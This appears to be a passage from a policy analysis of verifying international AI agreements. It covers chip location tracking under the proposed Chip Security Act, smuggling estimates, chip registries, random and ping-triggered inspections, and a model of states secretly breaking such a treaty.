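The technical reply is correct, but China had some reason to connect tracking with remote control. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, had earlier planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act does not require kill switches but leaves more invasive mechanisms for later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Many Chinese customers would also not be reassured to learn that an American company, subject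 to American law, was keeping the data.

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 7 December 2026. The original text, the *Chip Security Act 2025*, would require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. The later version would accept attestations by companies as well as audits and remote checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott approved adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Senator Jim Banks then said that the defence bill included export-control legislation from Tom Cotton, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act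 in the Senate, so that Act is probably one of the three bills.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

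Foster wants the Act to pass, but Nvidia's decision later that month to require overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software supports his account. The company is also creating a compliance chief position that will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

The industry's objection about cost is stronger for cheap chips than for AI chips. In *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an executive at the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that adding location tracking would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Even a much larger increase would hardly affect the price of an H100.

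The Act's main weakness as a basis for a treaty is that it would cover only chips that go abroad, so China would learn nothing about those in American data centres. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would even have limited one option, periodic certification, to companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. A mutual system would have to cover both countries' chips, including those Huawei makes in China. Each side would need landmarks it trusted near the other's data centres, and both would have to watch factories install the identity keys.

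A treaty could reuse the timing method from export controls with little change, because it relies on the speed of light, which is the same for both sides. Commercial use would also show how often honest owners fail the test. But China would have little reason to trust keys that an American company had issued under American export rules, and those rules may encourage Chinese buyers to choose Huawei's chips instead. The two sides would therefore still have to build most of the trusted hardware together.

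## Could location checks expose a hidden AI project?

Location checks alone could not expose a hidden AI project, because a remote check covers only chips that are registered and respond. If a government built a secret data centre entirely from unregistered chips, no landmark would send them challenges, and every registered chip would still pass. Better security hardware would not help, since the secret chips need not contain it. A treaty would also need a nearly complete list of the world's AI chips and a way to keep it complete.

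*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives three reasons to keep such a registry even after manufacturers start sealing chips into flexHEG enclosures. Inspectors need it to choose enclosures at random and check them for tampering. Governments need it to identify who controls a device used to break the rules, so they know whom to punish. It would also help inspectors notice when owners were gathering chips without enclosures into clusters large enough for forbidden work.

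A registry would be unnecessary only if nobody could tamper with a flexHEG device without destroying it, the devices blocked every violation by themselves, and ordinary chips posed no danger. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions might eventually be met, but almost certainly not by the time states first rely on flexHEG.

### Counting the chips that already exist

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to report their chips. Authorities would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip companies and server makers, and foreign inspectors would check samples of the records.

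The draft's appendix gives authorities much longer to find small clusters. They would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they would need two years to find the rest. Most chips are in a few large facilities, so the early stages would cover most of the computing power. However, twenty undiscovered clusters of 50 H100s would contain a thousand chips, which the draft estimates could reach its training limit in a month, or in about 12 days with faster, less precise arithmetic. Splitting the run between sites would slow it somewhat.

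Smuggling shows how many chips can escape official records. Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 without naming its source. The closest match is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of these chips were more powerful than an H100, so together they equal about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's AI compute. One per cent of them could reach the draft treaty's training limit in under two days at the speed the treaty assumes.

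Epoch AI combined two methods. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, but they are not fully independent because some cases appear in both. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) also ranged widely, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

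Chips smuggled into China are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal there, so Beijing could order their owners to declare them. But the United States could not check those declarations against Nvidia's sales records, because the records would show the chips going to other countries.

A physical count can at least reveal that chips are missing. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap gave investigators a reason to ask where the other roughly 50,000 were, though nobody has proved that they went to China.

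Chips made in China would not appear in American sales records. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, while about a million Nvidia GPUs entered China legally. American officials would have to rely on production records from Huawei and its suppliers to count existing chips, and would need access to Chinese factories to count new ones.

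### Following new chips from the factory

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor the production of memory and logic chips, then follow them through packaging, testing and assembly. Any plant, in China or elsewhere, that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, could accept inspectors without formally joining the treaty. It already allows nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

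Factory inspectors would also need to check that the security hardware was genuine. For the guarantee processors in flexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie propose security cameras, a representative of each major bloc on site, and tests by an organisation other than the manufacturer. Experts would also examine about one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, this sample would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, though the experts would still have to recognise the flaw.

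Custody records would show who held the chips at each stage after they left the factory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires governments to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, obtain approval and let inspectors watch. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Without this rule, a government could write off thousands of good chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

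Cameras could watch the racks in a data centre while inspectors checked any equipment leaving the building. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also suggests inspecting data centres for hidden rooms during construction. These measures would make it harder to remove a registered chip unnoticed, but they would not help find a chip that was already missing when the census began.

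### What random inspections can find

Suppose a registry lists one million chips, and 10,000 of them are missing from their declared sites. Inspectors choose 300 chips at random and go to see whether each is there. Every choice has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still in place, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If only 1,000 chips are missing, the probability of detection falls to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent. If the hidden chips were never registered, the probability is zero no matter how many chips inspectors check.

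The calculation assumes that inspectors choose individual chips at random, which would involve a lot of travel. If the million chips were spread evenly across 100 sites, a sample of 300 would send inspectors to about 95 of them. Inspectors might prefer to visit three sites and count every chip there, but if all 10,000 missing chips came from one site, this would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding the gap.

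Inspectors also have to arrive before a government can return the chips it has moved. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A government with a secret site near the cluster might be able to bring its chips back in that time, unless cameras or inspectors were already watching the entrances.

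### What a failed ping adds

A ping system could check all one million chips every day, and a failed check would give inspectors a reason to visit. Suppose 1,000 chips are missing and fail their checks, along with 1 per cent of the chips still in place. Inspectors would have about 11,000 failures to investigate, and about one in eleven would be a missing chip. Inspecting 32 of the failures at random would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. They would need to inspect about 3,000 chips drawn at random from the whole registry to have the same chance.

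The benefit depends on how often chips in the right place fail the check. Faults, power cuts and slow networks can all delay a reply, and Brass and Aarne feared that these chips might fail more than half the time. If they failed half the time, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks to have the same chance. A government could also cause outages deliberately to hide the real gaps among false alarms.

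These figures assume that missing chips fail their location checks. They would keep passing if a government had copied their identity keys or moved the chips only a few kilometres, and inspectors who investigated only failures would never look for them. Some inspections would therefore still have to be random.

### Why speed matters

Even if inspectors eventually find a secret project, the government running it may already have gained a decisive lead. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of this problem in which two rival blocs can each keep to an agreement or secretly break it. If one is caught cheating, the other also abandons the agreement and they race to develop AI.

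The model gives a value of 1 to continued cooperation and 0 to either losing the race or a catastrophe that harms both sides. Neither bloc gains by cheating if:

value of winning × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × probability that the first to cheat wins < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, and that a race might have a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement is then stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. That chance may be close to 50 per cent if the other side detects the cheating quickly, but it rises as the cheating side's lead grows. If winning were worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold would fall to 56 per cent, and detection would have to be almost immediate.

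If catastrophe is likely enough, cheating is never worthwhile, however slow detection is. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold probability as 1 divided by the value of winning, but their inequality implies 1 minus that fraction. When winning is worth 1.5, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed one third, not two thirds.

The best argument for adding pings to a treaty is that they could reveal missing chips sooner. By the draft treaty's estimate, 10,000 H100s could reach its training limit in just over a day, but governments might update their chip registers only every 90 days. A daily ping might not prompt an inspection in time to stop such a run, but it could reveal the missing chips before they had done months of further training. Passing the limit would not by itself put the secret project in the lead, since existing models have used more compute, so a delay of a few weeks might be tolerable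 for a small violation. The same delay would be much more dangerous if the secret site held 100,000 chips.

The model probably makes cheating look less attractive than it is. It treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe such as nuclear war, although Aarne and Petrie accept that most states would prefer defeat. It also leaves out false alarms. If governments abandoned an agreement whenever a chip failed to respond, an ordinary network fault could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages, with a request for an explanation and a focused investigation before any demand that a data centre pause its work.

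### How much do the main proposals rely on location?

The scheme by Harack and colleagues at Oxford relies mainly on physical access to known data centres, so governments would need intelligence or another method to find undeclared sites.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. The layers use security features in chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. To find hidden clusters, they would mainly inspect random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, use hardware that blocks forbidden work, and rely on people to reveal secret projects. Pings are not among these main methods. They treat satellite images and searches of suspected sites only as supplements, because a government could build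 underground or divide the work among small clusters.

People may be a good source of evidence about a hidden project because large AI projects involve so many of them. Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. But Baker and colleagues warn that a government could use a small, carefully watched team, and that AI could reduce the staff a project needs. Their scheme is also less demanding than the MIRI draft because it aims to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months.

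Scher and colleagues use the widest mix of methods and rate how useful each would be for checking another country. They expect mandatory reports, sales records and whistleblowers to be very useful for clusters of all sizes from 16 to 100,000 H100s. They rate satellites as very useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more. They rate tracking chips through their firmware as somewhat useful for clusters of about 100 or fewer, mainly against private owners, because a government could refuse the firmware update or break the chip's security. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not field tests.

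The MIRI draft also allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. Under its third article, these need approval from a council that would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. Unless another provision overrides this rule, either country could block an inspection of its own secret project.

### Would site data reveal too much?

A government might object that a rival could use a list of AI data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same danger when they disclosed their nuclear bases. Satellites can also find the largest data centres without any declaration. The objection is stronger for smaller sites, and the MIRI draft does little to ease it. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips into declared facilities is that other countries could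 disable them more easily if a government persistently broke the agreement.

Remote checks would protect secrecy mainly by reducing the number of inspections, as long as few chips at their declared sites failed the check. Supporters can point out that an inspector sees the building, its equipment and its security, while Scher and Thiergart note that a remote check needs no physical access and may disclose only a chip's general location. But a general location would not show whether a chip had left its declared site, and the registry would already contain the site's address.

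Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at these sites, which might persuade governments to accept the treaty. But governments could also hide forbidden work there, because foreign inspectors would have the least freedom to look.
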